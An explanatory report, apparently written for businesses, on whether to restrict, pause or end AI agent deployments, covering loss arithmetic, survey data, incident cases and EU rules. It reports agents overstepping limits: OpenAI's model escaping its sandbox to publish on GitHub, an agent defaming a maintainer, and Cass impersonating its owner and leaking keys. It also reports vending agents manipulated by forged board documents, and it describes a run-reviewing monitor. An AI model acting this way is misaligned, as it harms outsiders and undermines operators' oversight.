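Continuing unchanged is the best option when the time lost to a missed action (L) is five hours, or 300 minutes, and the worst when it is 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes. Under the present set-up, one task in 50 contains a missed action, so the average loss per task is 6 minutes in the first case and 60 minutes in the second. More checking reduces the frequency to one task in 200 but adds six minutes to every task. Restricting the agent to drafts leaves the frequency at one in 50 but limits the damage from each missed action.

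In this example, restricting the agent to drafts becomes better than continuing once L exceeds 360 minutes (six hours). More checking is never the best of the four options. If the work can't be done as drafts, continuing is best when L is up to about 445 minutes, more checking is best from there to about 3,200 minutes, and ending the deployment is best above that.

Operators rarely know L this precisely. Suppose the firm thinks L is probably 300 but might be 3,000. Drafts only loses the firm 1.2 minutes a task if L is 300 and saves it 52.8 minutes if L is 3,000, so it is the better choice on average if the chance that L is 3,000 is more than about one in 45.

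This result depends on the cap. If the agent can still delete files, stopping it from sending email does not limit the damage from a deletion. People may also send drafts without reading them. If about a quarter of the missed actions got past the person and each caused a loss of 3,000 minutes, the saving would disappear. Limiting the agent to drafts also stops saving time if the person has to do more than about 21 of the original 30 minutes of work by hand.

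### What the sum leaves out

L includes only the operator's time, although an agent's mistake may take up more of other people's. Suppose a missed action takes up 300 minutes of the firm's time and 600 of its suppliers'. If the firm counts both, continuing saves 4.65 minutes a task, while limiting the agent to drafts still saves 15.45. The firm's choice would therefore depend on whether it counted its suppliers' time.

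An average can also make a ruinous loss look acceptable. A large company can absorb a 50-hour repair, but a self-employed person might lose customers during that week. Legal claims need separate consideration, as do the fees and breaches of confidence that the formula leaves out. If the agent might cause a harm that the operator could not defend to the person affected, a positive saving is a poor reason to continue.

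### Restriction from the start

Many organisations restrict agents before anything goes wrong. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in use or in pilot trials. Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent ran before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

The interviews suggest that teams chose these limits to make agents more reliable. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the main sequence of work in advance. One agent investigated technical incidents and wrote reports for engineers but could not change the live system. Other teams required approval at critical steps, or tested an agent's changes in a sandbox before using them. Some first offered their agents only to employees, because mistakes did less harm inside the company and experts were nearby.

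The percentages are less certain than the general pattern. Even with a random sample of 60 answers, the true figure for ten steps could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 79%. This sample was not random, because many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks and the study looked for successful deployments. Agents have also become more capable since 2025. Pan and colleagues did not measure whether the limits prevented unauthorised actions, and an agent can still send a damaging email in a single step.

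### Why operators restricted or ended real deployments

Supervision time wasn't clearly the deciding factor in any of the six cases below, though it may have contributed to the company rollbacks.

| Case | Decision | Likely main reason |
|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun, a coding agent | Apparently curtailed after six more days | Harm to an outsider and the resulting attention |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Paused, then restored with limits | Unauthorised actions |
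| The Wall Street Journal's vending agent | Ended after three weeks | A planned test, with heavy losses |
| Hannah Fry's agent Cass | Threatened with deletion during a short trial | Lack of sales |
| Company rollbacks described by Gartner | Trimmed, paused or dropped | Money, unclear value and weak risk controls |
| ChatGPT Agent | Most early users stopped using it | No clear use |

#### MJ Rathbun

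In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it, and the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), included in the AI Incident Database, quotes the agent's anonymous operator. The operator described sending "five to ten word replies with min supervision" and usually told the agent to answer comments without asking. When the agent reported complaints about the hit piece, the operator told it to act more professionally, then left it running for six days.

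The operator has not explained the delay. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports Shambaugh's theory that the operator was too interested in the "social experiment" to stop it. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's account on the code-sharing site GitHub became inactive. This suggests that the operator ended or greatly reduced the agent's activity, but doesn't prove that the agent has stopped.

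The operator supervised the agent so little that they can't have been reacting to the burden of supervision. The agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh. The operator's count of time spent on the agent would not have included the hours that Shambaugh, according to an earlier post in the AI Incident Database, spent that day writing a public reply.

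The agent may not have acted alone. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that it wrote the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. If the operator directed the attack, it was a misuse of the agent rather than a failure to supervise it.

#### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI paused internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods because it took actions nobody had approved. In one case described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the company had told the model to post some results only on its internal Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub, as the public benchmark's instructions required. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other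 people had already used the method in their own work.

During the pause, OpenAI built tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low-severity. One of these was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

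OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. Supervision time became important only at this stage. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and the company has since tuned it to interrupt users less often.

This is OpenAI's account of its own safeguards, but the sequence is useful to other operators. Few can retrain a model, but many could use a test account to repeat the task that went wrong before restoring the agent's access.

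#### The vending agent and Cass

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a vending agent called Claudius in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom in November 2025. Joanna Stern's article for the Journal, which To Vima republished, reports that journalists there persuaded it to set every price to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and ran up a deficit of more than $1,000. A second version had another agent as its boss, but a reporter used forged board documents to persuade both agents to make everything free again.

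Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* says Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase. That limit couldn't stop it from giving stock away, and 12 purchases at the limit would have used up nearly all of the balance.

Andon Labs switched the agent off after three weeks. Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, writes that the results forced the team to do so. Neither Stern nor Anthropic gives that reason. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the newsroom trial as an extension of a test in which the company's staff had already spent months trying to trick the agent. The test was meant to reveal such losses, so they may not be the reason it ended when it did.

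When Claudius, an agent serving customers in Anthropic's own offices, ran into problems, Anthropic changed the set-up instead of ending the project. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them was among the most effective changes. Adding a supervising agent helped less. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and Anthropic notes that it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. An operator who responds to an incident by adding a second copy of the same model may gain little.

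Hannah Fry, a mathematician, and Brendan Maginnis, a software engineer, built an agent called Cass and let it use email, social media accounts and a payment card for about two weeks. According to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), Cass ran up more than $100 in usage costs in a failed attempt to buy 50 paperclips. Fry's team later told Cass they would delete it if its online mug shop made no sale by 9 a.m., and the shop made none by then.

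Two of Cass's actions were each a better reason to suspend it than poor sales. It had already written to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. When Fry posed as an engineer, it also gave away its passwords and keys and posted them on a public website. After the leak, deleting Cass without cancelling its keys would have left the accounts open to anyone who had copied them.

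The deadline also seems to have made the agent more reckless. It emailed a newspaper editor and sent a stream of promotional messages. Operators should therefore keep their triggers in their own notes, not in the agent's instructions. Maginnis attributed the danger to the combination of private data, internet access and instructions from untrusted people. Removing one of these would restrict the agent without ending the deployment.

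#### Rollbacks and lack of use

Companies often reduce their use of agents for ordinary business reasons. Anushree Verma, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told ITPro in *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026) that pilots fail because of unclear value, rising costs and inadequate risk controls. She also sees growing interest in putting agents into full use, so companies are mostly cutting selected projects rather than giving up on agents.

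The rising costs may include hidden supervision time. ITPro points out that a team can handle manual oversight in a small trial, while a wider deployment needs stricter security rules, integration and compliance checks. A company that doesn't count the trial team's hours may learn what supervision costs only after expanding. The article gives an analyst's general impression and doesn't report how many companies cut back or why, so it can't show how much supervision contributed.

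The decline of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had more to do with many people not knowing what it was for. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, citing The Information, reports that the agent had four million weekly paying users at its launch peak and fewer than one million within months. Many people also didn't know it existed, and it had problems with speed, reliability and security. Some early users were probably just curious, so the fall doesn't mean that three million people tried to delegate real work and gave up.

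People who gradually stop using an agent may never formally end the deployment, so the agent can keep access to their mail or files while nobody watches it. The imaginary firm therefore treats 30 days without use as a trigger.

### Whether builders should recall agents

Some critics want the government to make this decision instead of operators. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (10 October 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that nobody can trust the current generation of agents, which he compared to cars with defective brakes. He called on the US government to recall them until companies fix the problem.

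The number of incidents gives his case some support. In September, Marcus's *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* cited Axios reporting that AI companies had recorded at least that many, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. This suggests that most incidents were minor, but some may have caused harm that nobody knows about. It is also hard to judge risk from the total without knowing the number of runs.

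A stronger argument for a recall is that agents can harm people like Shambaugh, who never agreed to deal with one. An operator can gain from continuing a deployment even when it harms outsiders. If even the companies that build the agents can't reliably contain them, telling a shop owner to supervise more carefully won't do much to protect those outsiders.

The main argument against a recall is that an agent's danger depends heavily on its access. Faulty brakes endanger whoever drives the car, but an agent that can only read a folder of invoices can't email a stranger. The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected support this point, because the set-up mattered in them as well as the model. A regulator would also have to decide which systems count as "open-ended", since many of those that Pan and colleagues studied follow fixed steps and might not qualify.

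A recall would also remove useful agents. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners, and 83% of those who had evaluated alternatives preferred the agent to other software or human work, though the sample leaned towards successful projects. A recall would be hard to enforce, too. Companies could withdraw their own services, but programs such as OpenClaw are open source, and people already run open models on their own computers.

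OpenAI's July post, which predates Marcus's call, contains another possible objection. The company argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it needs limited, monitored use to find failures. This is a persuasive reason to keep testing but a weaker defence of selling agents with broad access to the public, because OpenAI found its problems among a small group of monitored users and then withdrew access.

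Marcus has also proposed less drastic measures. In PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, he asked for industry standards that could develop over time, as in finance. In November, he repeated his call for independent scientific review like that of the US Food and Drug Administration in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*. Evidence from deployments supports narrow default permissions more clearly than it supports withdrawing every agent. The case for a recall is strongest for products that combine broad account access with an open internet connection and leave monitoring to people who can't do it.

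### When EU law requires suspension

The European Union's AI Act will require deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to suspend use of a system if it poses an unacceptable risk. Article 26(5), as summarised in Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations and what enterprises must do*, will also require them to monitor the system and tell its provider immediately about serious incidents. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so they shouldn't delete them as soon as they end a deployment.

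These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, these dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 26.

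Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is used for. The stand-alone category covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that screens job applicants could fall within it, but one that answers suppliers' questions about invoices probably would not. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no deployer duties under the Act. This exemption would cover someone whose agent sorts private mail, but not a self-employed piano tuner who uses one for business.
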